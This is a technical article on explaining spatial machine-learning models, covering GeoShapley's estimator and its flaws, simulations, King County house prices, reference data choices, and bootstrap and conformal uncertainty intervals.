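The base $\phi_0$ is the average prediction over the background data, and $\phi_{GEO}$ is the effect of location. For each other feature $j$, $\phi_j$ is the contribution that does not depend on location, and $\phi_{(GEO,j)}$ is the feature's interaction with location.

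### One equation for each group of players

GeoShapley finds these terms by regression. For the house in the first section, the design matrix $Z$ has a row for each group of players and a column for each unknown. A 1 means that the term is part of that group's prediction, shown in the last column in thousands of dollars:

| Group | Size | Location | Size × location | Base | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
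| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 400 |
| Size | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 450 |
| Location | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 480 |
| Size and location | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 570 |

Each row is an equation. The first gives a base of 400, the second a size effect of 50, the third a location effect of 80, and the last leaves 40 for the interaction effect. Ordinary SHAP gave size 70 and location 100 because it added half of the interaction effect to each.

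Every further feature adds two columns and doubles the number of rows. With building quality as a second feature, there are eight groups but only six unknowns, so the equations may not all hold exactly. GeoShapley then takes the weighted least-squares solution, which has the same form as the GWR formula, with groups of players in place of house sales:

$$\phi = (Z^{T} W Z)^{-1} Z^{T} W v, \qquad w(s) = \frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{s}\, s\,(p-s)}$$

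Here $v$ is the list of predictions, $p$ is the number of players with location counted once, and $w(s)$ is the weight of a group of size $s$. These are the weights of Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP. They are largest for very small and very large groups, which isolate single contributions best. For the empty group and the full group the formula gives an infinite weight, so the software uses 100 million. In practice this fixes the base at the reference prediction and makes the terms add up to the actual prediction. The software solves the regression once for each reference observation and averages the results.

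The number of predictions needed depends on the number of ordinary features. Eight ordinary features, plus the location columns treated as one feature, make 512 groups, so explaining one house against 50 reference houses takes 25,600 predictions. Extra location columns don't add to this total, since they all enter and leave together.

### Two problems with the interaction terms

The formulas printed in the GeoShapley paper do not agree with this regression. For $\phi_{GEO}$ and $\phi_j$, Li prints the ordinary Shapley formula with location as one player, which already includes half of each location interaction. The paper then adds a separate interaction term:

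$$\phi_{(GEO,j)} = \sum_S \frac{s!\,(p-s-2)!}{p!}\,\Delta_{GEO,j}(S)$$

For the house, these formulas give 70 for size, 100 for location and 20 for the interaction. These add up to 190, but the prediction is only 170 above the base. The weights in the interaction formula also add up to $1/p$, so in a model with ten players, the formula would give 4 for an interaction of 40.

The error seems to be confined to the printed formulas. Jiao and Tao (2025), in *Geographical Gaussian Process Regression*, published a copy of the GeoShapley code with their model, and that code solves the regression above. The code also has a function that converts the results into ordinary Shapley values by adding half of each interaction to the feature's effect and half to location's, which would make no sense if those effects still included the halves.

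The regression has a weakness of its own, however. The design matrix has a column for each feature's interaction with location but none for interactions between ordinary features. Suppose a model adds $60,000 to the price of any house that is both large and well built, wherever it stands, and the reference house is neither. Ordinary SHAP gives $30,000 each to size and quality and nothing to location. Solving GeoShapley's regression for the eight groups gives these values:

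| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Size | $20,000 |
| Quality | $20,000 |
| Size × location | $20,000 |
| Quality × location | $20,000 |
| Location | −$20,000 |

The total is correct, but three of the five terms involve location, which this model ignores. Li writes that the location terms vanish when a model contains no spatial effects, but with this estimator that is true only if the ordinary features do not interact. If well-built houses cluster in certain districts, a map of the size interaction would show a premium for size there that is not caused by location.

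An analyst can improve the calculation without further predictions by computing each location interaction directly from the groups, as TreeSHAP does, and subtracting half of it from each of the Shapley values of location and the feature. This still gives 50, 80 and 40 for the first house, and it gives $30,000, $30,000 and zero for every location term in the second example. Getting interaction values from a weighted regression is difficult. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024), which presents a method for the standard Shapley interaction index, describes the task as a long-standing open problem.

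To compare GeoShapley with GWR, Li converts the contributions into spatially varying coefficients:

$$\hat{\beta}_j = \frac{\phi_j + \phi_{(GEO,j)}}{x_j - E(x_j)}$$

This division is unreliable near the mean, so by default the software instead uses GWR smoothing, the method Li used for Chicago. In the copy that Jiao and Tao published, the default also leaves out $\phi_j$, so the map shows how much each local slope differs from the general one. A zero on such a map means an average slope, which is easy to mistake for no effect.

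### Seven models of the same artificial data

GeoShapley's paper, published in the *Annals of the American Association of Geographers* in 2024, tests the method on data with a known rule. Li placed 2,500 observations on a grid of 50 by 50 and calculated the outcome as

$$y = f_0(u,v) + \beta_1(u,v)\,X_1 + \beta_2(u,v)\,X_2 + 2X_3 + X_4^2$$

The location effect $f_0$ is highest in the middle of the grid. The slope $\beta_1$ changes along one diagonal and $\beta_2$ along the other, and both average 3. Li drew the four features at random between −2 and 2.

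Li first applied GeoShapley directly to this formula, without fitting a model, and recovered all five effects exactly. This is a useful check on the software, but an easy one, because every term in the formula has its own place in the design matrix and no two ordinary features interact. All contributions of $X_4$ were positive, as expected with a single reference point at $X_4 = 0$. If the whole data set were the reference, the contribution would be $X_4^2 - 4/3$, which is negative for more than half of the observations.

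In the harder test, Li added a random error with a variance of 1 to the data, trained seven models and explained each with GeoShapley. Li trained the machine-learning models and the linear regression on three quarters of the observations and calculated their R² on the remaining quarter. For MGWR, Li calculated R² on the same data used to fit the model, because its software could not predict new observations.

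| Model | R² | Effects in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.757 | Constant slopes only |
| Random forest | 0.906 | Traces of all effects, with much noise |
| MGWR | 0.943 | Location effect, varying slopes and linear effect, but no U-shape |
| XGBoost | 0.964 | All effects |
| Support vector machine | 0.969 | All effects, almost exactly |
| Gaussian process | 0.971 | All effects, almost exactly |
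| Neural network | 0.971 | All effects, almost exactly |
| The true rule | 0.975 | |

MGWR fell 3.2 percentage points short of the ceiling, and the U-shaped effect of $X_4$ is large enough to explain the whole gap. A ceiling of 0.975 with an error variance of 1 implies a total variance of about 40. The U-shaped effect has a variance of 64/45, or about 1.4, which is 3.6 percent of the total. A straight line captures none of it because $X_4$ is spread evenly around zero. Li also noticed that MGWR's maps of the varying slopes were somewhat inaccurate, and suspected that the curve it could not fit had distorted them.

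The random forest is more worrying because its maps were noisy and inaccurate despite an R² of 0.906, which would satisfy many analysts of house prices. Li suggests that the smooth models did best because they handle continuous boundaries better than trees do, and the true effects in this simulation were all smooth. The maps were compared by eye, so the study doesn't measure how much closer the neural network came to the true effects than XGBoost did.

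Two studies from 2025 repeated this test with newer models. Deng, Li and Wang (2025), in *Improving the Computational Efficiency and Explainability of GeoAggregator*, used a transformer, a neural network that here predicts the value at each point from a sequence of its neighbours. Their artificial outcome was the sum of two features, each multiplied by a slope that varied across the map. GeoShapley recovered both slope maps from the transformer and from XGBoost, although XGBoost's had more stray points and visible straight edges where the trees had split the map. Explaining the transformer took about 1,800 seconds on a laptop, and explaining XGBoost took about 100.

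When GeoShapley removes location from such a model, the software of Deng and colleagues replaces the coordinates but keeps each point's true neighbours in the input. Much of the model's information about a place comes from those neighbours, so a prediction "without location" still uses that information, and the location terms may be too small.

Jiao and Tao explained a Gaussian process that also compares places by how similar their features are. On artificial data, they found its slope maps very similar to MGWR's. They also report a clear advantage over ordinary machine-learning models, but they based this comparison on the maps in Li's paper, which came from a different, less noisy data set. Li's own Gaussian process was nearly perfect on that data, which leaves little room for an advantage.

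### Coordinates or Moran eigenvectors

All the machine-learning models in Li's simulation received location as two coordinates. Many analysts prefer Moran eigenvectors, which come from the table of neighbours $C$:

$$\left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T\right) C \left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T\right) = E \Lambda E^T$$

The brackets on either side of $C$ subtract averages from its rows and columns. Each column of $E$ is an eigenvector, a map with one number per place, and the maps are uncorrelated with each other. Its eigenvalue, the matching entry in $\Lambda$, is larger for broad gradients than for fine-grained patterns. A weighted sum of these maps can approximate almost any smooth surface, so a linear regression that multiplies each feature by the eigenvectors can represent slopes that vary over space.

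Machine-learning models may not need this help. Li and Zhan Peng, in *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?*, reviewed three earlier studies that reported gains from eigenvectors and found that two had never tried plain coordinates. The third was the Fairfax study, where the difference was only 0.004 in R². Li and Peng then made a direct comparison on artificial data:

$$y = 3 + (\beta_1 X_1 + X_1^2) + (\beta_2 X_2 + 2X_2) + \varepsilon$$

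Each feature has one effect that varies across the map and one that is the same everywhere. The slopes $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are smooth random surfaces with an average of zero, and $\beta_1$ changes over shorter distances than $\beta_2$. Li and Peng generated the data twice, once on a grid of 2,500 cells and once on the irregular map of 3,109 US counties.

They calculated 200 eigenvectors from each of two tables of neighbours. One table counts places that touch, and the other uses weights that fade with distance. They gave the models either all 200 eigenvectors or a selection made by LASSO, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. The best selection for every machine-learning model came from the distance weights and the stricter of two LASSO criteria, and kept 60 eigenvectors on the grid and 92 for the counties. Even so, coordinates gave a higher cross-validated R² every time:

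| Model | Grid, coordinates | Grid, best eigenvectors | Counties, coordinates | Counties, best eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.860 | 0.822 | 0.842 | 0.796 |
| LightGBM | 0.942 | 0.915 | 0.931 | 0.894 |
| XGBoost | 0.935 | 0.914 | 0.929 | 0.900 |
| TabNet | 0.955 | 0.872 | 0.948 | 0.889 |

LightGBM is closely related to XGBoost, and TabNet is a neural network for tabular data. A linear regression without location scored 0.465 on the grid and 0.471 for the counties, while the best eigenvector regression with linear effects scored 0.807 and 0.832.

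TabNet had the most trouble with large numbers of inputs. With all 200 eigenvectors from touching cells, its R² on the grid was 0.529, barely better than ignoring location. The 20-minute limit on each training session may partly explain this, since it restricts a neural network with 202 inputs more than one with four, but analysts working with real data also have limited time.

With coordinates included, the GeoShapley maps from TabNet, LightGBM and XGBoost closely resembled the true slopes, and the curves for $X_1$ and $X_2$ had the right shapes. The tree models' maps were blockier than TabNet's. The random forest again did worst, and understated how much the slopes varied, especially for $\beta_1$.

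The maps from the eigenvector models were similar overall but contained artefacts, small patches that do not exist in the true slopes. Li and Peng trace them to eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which have patchwork patterns. In practice, these artefacts would be easy to misread, because people hope to find local detail such as a few counties where a feature seems to matter more. The patches accurately reflect the model, so improving the explanation method would not remove them.

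The advantage of coordinates depends on the kind of process. Both true slopes varied smoothly across space, so places with similar coordinates had similar slopes. Li and Peng point out that this pattern fails for flows on a network, where New York may be more closely tied to Florida than to places in between. It also fails for negative spatial autocorrelation, where neighbours tend to differ, as competing shops might. In a small demonstration, models with coordinates captured the positive autocorrelation in a mixed pattern but largely missed the negative.

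### Curves that look like non-stationarity

In both simulations, the machine-learning models separated curved effects from varying slopes, even when $X_1$ had both. This was possible because the features were scattered at random. Every neighbourhood contained values from −2 to 2, so the data covered the whole curve in each part of the map. Real features cluster, which can make the two kinds of effect impossible to tell apart.

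Local regression fits a curved relationship with slopes that vary by location, as with the house sizes in the first section. If $y = x^2$ everywhere and $x$ rises steadily from west to east across a city, GWR estimates a slope of about 4 where $x$ is about 2 and about 16 where $x$ is about 8.

*The GWR route map* (2020), a guide to applying the method, traces GWR to locally weighted regression, which draws a curve by fitting lines to observations with similar values of $x$. GWR instead fits lines to observations from nearby places. If $x$ rises steadily along a line from west to east, nearby places have similar values of $x$, so the two techniques use the same observations and return the same slopes. Those slopes can be read either as a curve in $x$ or as a map of an effect that varies by place.

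No other method can do better when location alone fixes $x$. Write $h$ for the value that $x$ has at a given location. Here are three different rules:

$$f_1 = x^2, \qquad f_2 = 2hx - h^2, \qquad f_3 = h^2$$

In the first, one curve holds for the whole city. In the second, the effect of $x$ is a straight line whose slope $2h$ depends on the place. In the third, $x$ has no effect. Since $x = h$ at every observed place, all three give the same outcomes. Any procedure that works only from the data must therefore return the same answer for all three cities, and that answer is wrong for at least two of them. Adding more observations with $x = h$ doesn't change this.

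Feature attribution has the same difficulty, though it is less obvious. A model has to make predictions for combinations that never occur, such as $x = 8$ in the west. For that combination, the three rules predict 64, 28 and 4. Compared with a reference place in the west where $x = 2$, a place in the east where $x = 8$ has an outcome that is 60 higher, and GeoShapley divides the 60 like this:

| Rule | Feature $x$ | Location | Interaction |
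|---|---|---|---|
| One curve | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Local straight lines | 24 | −36 | 72 |
| Location only | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Each row is an exact explanation of its rule. A tree model trained on these data could approximate any of these rules, because a split on $x$ and a split on the coordinate sort the observations identically. The order of the columns may determine which split the model uses.

Murakami and Griffith (2020), in *Balancing spatial and non-spatial variation in varying coefficient modeling*, ran into this problem with two features on a 40 by 40 grid. One was the distance from the centre, which could stand for the distance to a park, and the other was the distance from a corner. Each feature's slope weakened as its value increased. They tried two versions of GWR, along with MGWR and a regression with Moran eigenvectors, and none of the four found the true slopes. All four also failed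 because two features create a second ambiguity, in which raising one slope at a place and lowering the other to match leaves the outcome unchanged.

A model that let each slope depend only on its own feature recovered both slopes accurately because Murakami and Griffith had built the right assumption into it. The data alone could not have supplied that assumption, and the model would have produced equally confident estimates for a city where the slopes depended on place and only happened to follow the features.

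Their proposal for real data is to allow both kinds of variation at once:

$$\beta_k = b_k + \beta_k^{(s)} + \beta_k^{(n)}$$

The first term is an average slope, the second varies over the map, and the third varies with the value of the feature. Murakami and Griffith give the example of crime, which may lower land prices only in the city centre, only above a certain level, or both. The method estimates how much each part varies and shrinks a part towards zero if the data give it little support. When applied to residential land prices, it found both kinds of variation. When location completely determines the feature, however, the shrinkage decides the split between them by favouring simpler patterns, so the result is only weak evidence about the city.

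Geographers who work on MGWR have accepted the criticism. In *Are We Modelling Spatially Varying Processes or Non-linear Relationships?*, Sachdeva, Fotheringham and colleagues (2022) argue that analysts should rule out a non-linear relationship before they attribute varying slopes to differences between places, and they offer a screening procedure that works with any local model. In a 2021 conference version, they tested the procedure on artificial data and on real housing and voting data, and said that every study of local slopes should use it.

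Sachdeva and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake. A generalised additive model fits one smooth curve per feature and applies it everywhere. If the true relationships are straight lines that get steeper towards the east, and $x$ is higher in the east, the model will produce a spurious curve. Replacing GWR with a more flexible non-spatial model therefore removes the risk of the first mistake but introduces the risk of this one.

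Harris earlier cited work from the 1990s onwards that treats non-linearity as a third effect in spatial data, alongside autocorrelation and varying slopes. Recent studies often look for it explicitly. For example, in *Identification of nonlinearity and spatial non-stationary effects of local drivers*, Guo and Hamm (2026) combine GWR, a random forest and SHAP to study air quality and carbon policy in the Yangtze River Delta. Using several methods covers more possibilities, but if a driver closely follows location, they all have to divide the same ambiguous pattern between the two.

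Most real features lie between the two extremes, with a trend across the map and some scatter around it. Two comparisons can then help distinguish a single curve from a relationship that depends on place. The first is between distant places with the same value of $x$, which should have the same slope if there is one curve and different slopes if the relationship depends on place. In the election study, one could make this comparison across regions using only counties with similar shares of graduates. The second is within a neighbourhood, where a curve should bend and a local straight line should not.

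How well the second comparison works depends on how widely the feature's values are scattered within a neighbourhood. Around $x = 2$, the curve $y = x^2$ differs from the straight line with slope 4 by $(x-2)^2$. If values in the neighbourhood range from 1 to 3, the difference at the ends is 1. If they range only from 1.9 to 2.1, it is 0.01, which any realistic amount of noise would hide. Because the difference shrinks with the square of the range, even a feature that looks moderately clustered can be hard to test. The random features in both of Li's simulations had the most scatter possible. Repeating those simulations with features as clustered as income or education would show how much of the models' success remains.

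## House prices around Seattle and the choice of reference data

Developers tend to build similar houses next to one another, so the features of real houses cluster in space, unlike the features in those simulations. In the GeoShapley paper, Li also applies the method to homes sold in 2014 and 2015 in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle and Bellevue. Li excluded houses with more than ten bedrooms, lots over 20,000 square feet and some very rural properties, which reduced the data from 21,613 sales to 16,581. The models predict the base-10 logarithm of the price from the two coordinates and eight features: living area, lot area, number of bathrooms, age, condition, view, waterfront and "grade", a rating of construction quality from 1 to 13.

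XGBoost predicted held-out sales best, with an R² of 0.908, followed by the random forest at 0.892, the neural network at 0.858 and linear regression at 0.763. The neural network had tied for first among the fitted models on Li's artificial data but came last among the machine-learning models here, so a smooth simulation is a poor guide to which model will suit house prices. XGBoost's errors had a Moran's I of only 0.037, so hardly any spatial pattern was left in them. This is reassuring about the predictions but doesn't show whether the model attributes prices to the right inputs, because an accurate model can still attribute the effect of better houses to location, or the reverse.

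### Location, size, quality and age

GeoShapley's terms add up on the log scale, so they multiply on the price scale. A term $\phi$ changes the price by $100\,(10^{\phi} - 1)$ percent. The starting point is a base of $430,788, the average predicted log price over the reference data, converted back to dollars. Across the 16,581 houses, the main terms have these ranges, in percent:

| Term | Lowest | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Highest |
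|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | −43 | −25 | +33 | +123 |
| Living area | −36 | −13 | +7 | +60 |
| Grade | −18 | −6 | +4 | +62 |
| Condition | −22 | −1 | +3 | +10 |
| Lot area | −20 | −3 | +3 | +12 |
| Age | −6 | −2 | +4 | +19 |
| Bathrooms | −8 | −3 | +1 | +7 |

Li estimates that a house in Bellevue would cost three to four times as much as an identical one in the rural south of the study area. This is close to the largest difference between any two locations in the table, a factor of 3.9. Moving a house from the lower to the upper quartile of locations raises the predicted price by 77 percent.

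Most of the curves are nonlinear. Price rises much more steeply with living area than with lot area. Grade makes little difference to the price of most houses but adds around 60 percent at the very top of the scale. Extra bathrooms raise the price up to the third, and any beyond that make no difference. Newer houses sell for more, and for most houses over 50 years old the contribution of age is indistinguishable from zero.

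The location effect is highest in central and northern Seattle and around Bellevue, and lowest in the southern outskirts. Li attributes the pattern to large employers such as Amazon, public transport, school districts and zoning that allows only single-family houses. These reasons are sensible, but they come from Li's knowledge of Seattle, since the model has no variable for any of them. Li also notes that the map resembles the intercepts from an earlier MGWR model of King County prices. But if both models lack the same variables, their location effects will agree whatever causes the pattern.

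The interactions with location are weak. The strongest, with age, is not statistically significant for most houses, but in Queen Anne, Capitol Hill and West Seattle older houses sell for more than expected from the general age curve. Li cites a newspaper report that owners have recently remodelled many of the old homes in such areas. If that explains the higher prices, age is acting as a proxy for renovation, and adding the year of renovation as a feature should shrink the interaction.

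A feature's dollar value can vary by location even when interactions on a log scale are weak. Suppose that some extra living space adds 10 percent to the price of any house. For an otherwise average house, that is about $24,000 in the cheapest location and $96,000 in the most expensive. A model of dollar prices fitted to the same data would therefore have a large interaction between size and location. Whether the two interact depends partly on whether the model predicts dollars or log dollars, and a reader who wants to know what an extra bedroom is worth in each district has to convert log-scale results back to dollars.

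### A waterfront house away from the water

All of these percentages depend on predictions in which background data replace the absent features. Li used 50 representative sales from k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups similar observations and summarises each group by its centre. For example, to calculate the outcome when only location and living area are present, the software creates 50 hybrid houses, each with the location and living area of the house being explained and the grade, age and other features of one reference sale. It then averages the model's 50 predictions.

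Using every sale as a reference would have taken about 8.5 million predictions for each house (512 × 16,581) instead of 25,600. Li calls this feasible but challenging.

Some hybrids combine a location and attributes that never occur together, most clearly in the case of waterfront. In Li's summary, waterfront contributes exactly zero for houses without it, which implies that the model treated none of the 50 reference sales as waterfront. If it had treated even one that way, houses without waterfront would show a slightly negative contribution. When a house on Lake Washington is explained, a quarter of the 512 groups include waterfront but not location, so 6,400 of the 25,600 predictions are for a waterfront house at the position of a sale that had no waterfront. XGBoost returns a price for each of them, but no real sale was available during training to correct it. The price therefore depends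 on the order in which the trees happened to split the data, as with the impossible combinations in the previous section.

The reference sales can be unrealistic because each k-means centre is an average. The centre of a group with houses on both shores of Lake Washington would lie in the lake. The grouping also depends on units. If coordinates are in metres and the features are not rescaled, a few hundred metres of distance would outweigh any difference in bathrooms or grade, so the 50 references would represent places much better than types of house.

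Li deliberately breaks the dependence between features to see how the model responds to each input separately. Mohammadi and Aslansefat point out that spatial features depend strongly on one another and on the coordinates, and that treating them as independent can bias Shapley values. They cite Kjersti Aas and colleagues, who in 2021 proposed filling in absent features with values that are plausible given the features present.

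### What a feature earns when the model ignores it

The two approaches differ in one condition. Let $x_S$ be the known values of the features in group $S$, and let $X_{\bar S}$ stand for the absent ones. Independent replacement, which GeoShapley uses, averages over the reference data whatever $x_S$ is:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Conditional replacement averages only over cases that match the known values:

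$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Take a model that uses only living area and predicts $300,000 for a small house and $700,000 for a large one. Half of the houses are large and half have a high grade. The two features are correlated, so that 80 percent of high-grade houses are large but only 20 percent of ordinary ones are. For a large, high-grade house, the predictions in thousands of dollars are:

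| Features that take part | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| Living area | 700 | 700 |
| Grade | 500 | 620 |
| Both | 700 | 700 |

Only the third row differs. Someone who knows just that the house has a high grade can expect it to be large, with a predicted price of $0.8 \times 700 + 0.2 \times 300 = 620$. Averaging over the two orders of joining, independent replacement gives living area 200 and grade nothing. Conditional replacement gives them

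$$\varphi_{\text{area}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(200 + 80) = 140, \qquad \varphi_{\text{grade}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(120 + 0) = 60$$

The explanation attributes $60,000 to grade, although the model does not use grade. A large house with an ordinary grade has the same predicted price of $700,000, but its conditional contributions are $260,000 for living area and −$60,000 for grade. The two houses therefore get different explanations even though the model does not distinguish between them.

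Whether this is a fault depends on what the analyst wants to know. An owner who disputes a tax valuation may ask whether the model would have valued the house differently with another grade. The correct answer is no, and independent replacement gives that answer. Conditional replacement is appropriate for asking how much knowing the grade helps someone predict the model's output, which could matter to a person who knows only part of a house's record.

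Neither result shows what buyers pay for. Suppose buyers care a great deal about construction quality, but the model has used living area as a substitute. Independent replacement still gives grade a value of zero because the model does not use it, even though quality affects what buyers pay. The conditional figure of 60 comes from the correlation between grade and living area, so it would be the same if buyers did not care about quality.

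Conditional replacement is also harder in practice. It requires the distribution of the absent features given each possible group of present ones, and with nine players there are hundreds of groups. Each distribution has to be estimated under its own assumptions. Independent replacement requires only a list of reference sales.

### When large houses share a neighbourhood

The same correlation can exist between housing and location. Suppose that half of the houses are in the east of a city, where 80 percent are large, and half in the west, where 20 percent are. A model starts from $300,000, adds $200,000 for a large house and adds $100,000 for any house in the east. The base is 450, in thousands, and the prediction for a large house in the east is 600. With GeoShapley's terms, the difference of 150 divides like this:

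| Term | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 50 | 110 |
| Size | 100 | 130 |
| Size × location | 0 | −90 |

With independent replacement, the location term is 50 because the model adds 100 in the east and nothing in the west, and the average house gets half of that. Conditional replacement raises the location term by 60 because a house in the east is more likely to be large, and raises the size term by 30 because a large house is more likely to be in the east. Both increases involve double counting, so the interaction term must be −90 to offset them. A map of the conditional terms would therefore show a strong location interaction even though the model has none.

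A map of conditional location effects resembles a map of neighbourhood price levels because it includes the effect of the kind of house that usually stands in each place. Li's map excludes that effect to the extent that the model has separated it from location. A location effect of +123 percent in King County means roughly that the 50 reference houses, moved to that spot with their own sizes and grades, would more than double in predicted price. The accuracy of this figure depends on how well the model predicts prices for modest houses in rich neighbourhoods. If few such houses were sold, XGBoost may have split the premium arbitrarily between location and grade, and the location share would still appear on the map as a property of the place.

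Conditional replacement avoids that problem because it only evaluates combinations that occur. In the extreme case where location and a feature completely determine each other, it gives the same explanation for every model that makes the same predictions on real houses, and divides the credit equally between location and the feature. All three rules in the previous section, where $x$ rose steadily from west to east, would receive this equal split. The split is stable, but it comes from the symmetry of the Shapley formula, and the data do not support it over any other division.

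### What the bootstrap intervals cover

Li used a bootstrap to put intervals around the King County results, as in the election study. Each round retrained XGBoost on sales drawn with replacement from the training set, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each GeoShapley value over all rounds are the ends of its 95 percent interval. Li's charts and maps grey out values whose interval includes zero.

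A contribution measures the difference from the reference houses, so it passes through zero where a house resembles them, even if the curve is steep there. A grey dot for a 60-year-old house means that its age makes no detectable difference compared with the references. Finding out whether age still matters after 50 would require comparing the contributions of houses aged 50 and 80.

Such intervals leave out any error that every refit shares, whether from a missing variable such as renovation or from the type of model. The random forest in Li and Peng's simulation understated how much the slopes varied, and bootstrapping a model that does this could produce narrow intervals around the wrong values. If the 50 references stay the same in every round, the intervals also leave out the effect of choosing different references.

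Mapping the age interaction house by house also creates a multiple-testing problem. If the interaction were zero everywhere, about 5 percent of well-calibrated intervals would still exclude zero, or some 830 of the 16,581 houses. Estimates for neighbouring houses depend on many of the same training sales, so these false findings would tend to form patches that look like neighbourhoods. A patch on the map would therefore be weak evidence alone, though the positive age effect in Queen Anne and Capitol Hill also has outside support.

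### Conformal intervals and GeoXCP

Conformal prediction needs only one fitted model and a calibration set of observations kept out of training, so it is faster than refitting a model hundreds of times. For house prices, the analyst calculates the absolute prediction error $s_i$ for each calibration sale and picks a cut-off from the sorted errors. With 99 calibration sales and a target coverage of 90 percent, the cut-off is the 90th smallest error. If that error is $80,000, each new prediction gets an interval of plus or minus $80,000.

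If the new sale is exchangeable with the calibration sales, meaning that any ordering of all 100 sales is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The error therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the cut-off. This guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of errors, although a poor model will give wide intervals.

Prices are harder to predict in some neighbourhoods than in others, so one width for the whole city will be too generous in some places and too narrow elsewhere. Lou, Luo and Meng (2025), in *GeoConformal Prediction*, give nearby calibration errors more weight, much as GWR does with nearby sales. In simplified form, the cut-off at a location $(u,v)$ is

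$$q(u,v) = \min\Bigl\{q : \sum_i w_i(u,v)\,\mathbf{1}(s_i \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha\Bigr\}$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, $\mathbf{1}(s_i \le q)$ is 1 for errors no larger than $q$ and 0 for the rest, and $\alpha$ is the accepted share of misses. Their intervals contained 93.67 percent of the actual house prices, against 81.00 percent at most for bootstrapping. A bootstrap that only refits the model is bound to do badly on this test, because it captures uncertainty about the average price of such houses and leaves out the variation between individual sales.

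Weighting weakens the guarantee, which now holds only if sales within a neighbourhood are exchangeable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatial Prediction for Nonstationary Spatial Processes* (2026) addresses processes for which this assumption is doubtful. Abrupt changes between neighbouring areas are the obvious risk, because errors on one side of a boundary then set the width of the prediction intervals on the other.

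In *GeoXCP*, Lou, Luo and colleagues (2025), including Li, extended the approach from predictions to explanations. The usage example on its page in PyPI, the public Python package index, trains XGBoost on 80 percent of the data and is meant to split the rest equally between calibration and testing. The user supplies the calibration coordinates, a bandwidth and a miss rate of 0.1, and the software returns SHAP values with intervals for the test locations.

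The second split in the printed example mistakenly starts from the full table instead of the held-out fifth, and the code will stop because the table and the coordinates have different lengths. A user who fixed this by supplying all the coordinates would calibrate partly on training data, which undermines the guarantee.

A predicted house price can be checked against the recorded sale price, but there is no record of true SHAP values to check an explanation against. The explainer in the example receives the model's prediction function, the features and the calibration coordinates, but no observed outcomes. Its calibration can therefore only compare attributions with other attributions derived from the same model. A 90 percent interval calibrated this way applies to the explanation of that model and is not guaranteed to cover the market's true pricing rule at the same rate.

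Lou and colleagues tested GeoXCP on simulated and real data, and report reliable explanations with effective measures of uncertainty. Simulations are the more informative test if they compare the intervals with both the true effects used to generate the data and the fitted model's SHAP values. Real data allow only the comparison with SHAP values, because the true effects are unknown.

Luo and Lou (2026), in *The Cartographer as Auditor*, build the method into an interactive map called Spatial Lens, which includes Seattle house prices. A user clicks on a place and sees the average size of each feature's SHAP values within a chosen radius, one kilometre in the Seattle example, beside the uncertainty from GeoXCP. Because the averages use absolute values, they don't show whether a feature such as living area raises or lowers prices.

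The explainer in the package's example never retrains the model, so its intervals cannot show how the attributions would change with another sample of sales, which Li's bootstrap measures. The intervals also don't account for the possibility that a different model predicts equally well for different reasons, a danger that *But are you sure* raises for explanations in general. They don't cover the choice between independent and conditional replacement either. In the grade example, that choice changes the contribution from zero to $60,000 with the same data and model.

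Coverage is also an average over many cases, and it applies to each interval separately, not to the whole explanation. With nine inputs, a 90 percent interval for each, and independent misses, all nine intervals would be right for only 39 percent of houses.

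## Models fitted place by place in Boston and Singapore

One XGBoost model covered all of King County, and GeoShapley then separated out the role of location. An analyst can instead fit a separate model around each place, as GWR does, and explain each model at its own location. Differences between places then appear as differences between models, without a location term.

Geographically weighted machine learning does this with trees in place of straight lines. At each location $(u,v)$, the software trains a model that minimises a weighted sum of errors:

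$$L(u,v) = \sum_j w_j(u,v)\,\ell(y_j, \hat{y}_j) + \Omega$$

Here $\ell$ is the error for observation $j$, $w_j(u,v)$ is its distance weight, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complex trees. Geographical random forests, which Georganos and colleagues introduced in 2021, are an early example.

### Four known patterns on a grid

Liu (2024), in *An ensemble framework for explainable geospatial machine learning models*, combined such local models with three explanation methods: SHAP, LIME and feature importance, which adds up how much a tree's splits on a feature reduce the error. Liu tested the framework, called XGeoML, on 900 points in a 30 by 30 grid, with four features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The coefficients all lie between 0 and 5. The first rises along a diagonal, the second fades outward from the centre, the third forms waves, and the fourth peaks around several centres.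 One artificial outcome is linear in the features, and the other is

$$y = \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \beta_3 X_3^2 + \beta_4 X_4^3 + \varepsilon$$

| Model | R², linear outcome | R², curved outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.775 | 0.37 |
| GWR | 0.989 | 0.70 |
| MGWR | 0.992 | 0.81 |
| Neural network, explained with GeoShapley | 0.956 | 0.76 (0.51 on test data) |
| Local boosted trees | 0.992 | 0.75 |

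GWR and MGWR recovered the coefficients accurately for the linear outcome, so the local trees offered no improvement. GeoShapley's raw slopes were noisy, but after GWR smoothing they resembled MGWR's.

On the curved outcome, Liu's framework captured the waves in $\beta_3$, while GWR, MGWR and GeoShapley did not. GeoShapley's failure is weak evidence against the method, because the neural network it explained had badly overfitted. GWR and MGWR failed because they map slopes, and the best straight line through $\beta_3 X_3^2$ is flat whatever the value of $\beta_3$, as with the U-shaped effect in Li's simulation. Liu's framework succeeded because it uses feature importance, which has no sign and grows with the size of $\beta_3$. Feature importance would also give coefficients of −3 and 3 the same score, but this test could not reveal that weakness because no true coefficient was negative.

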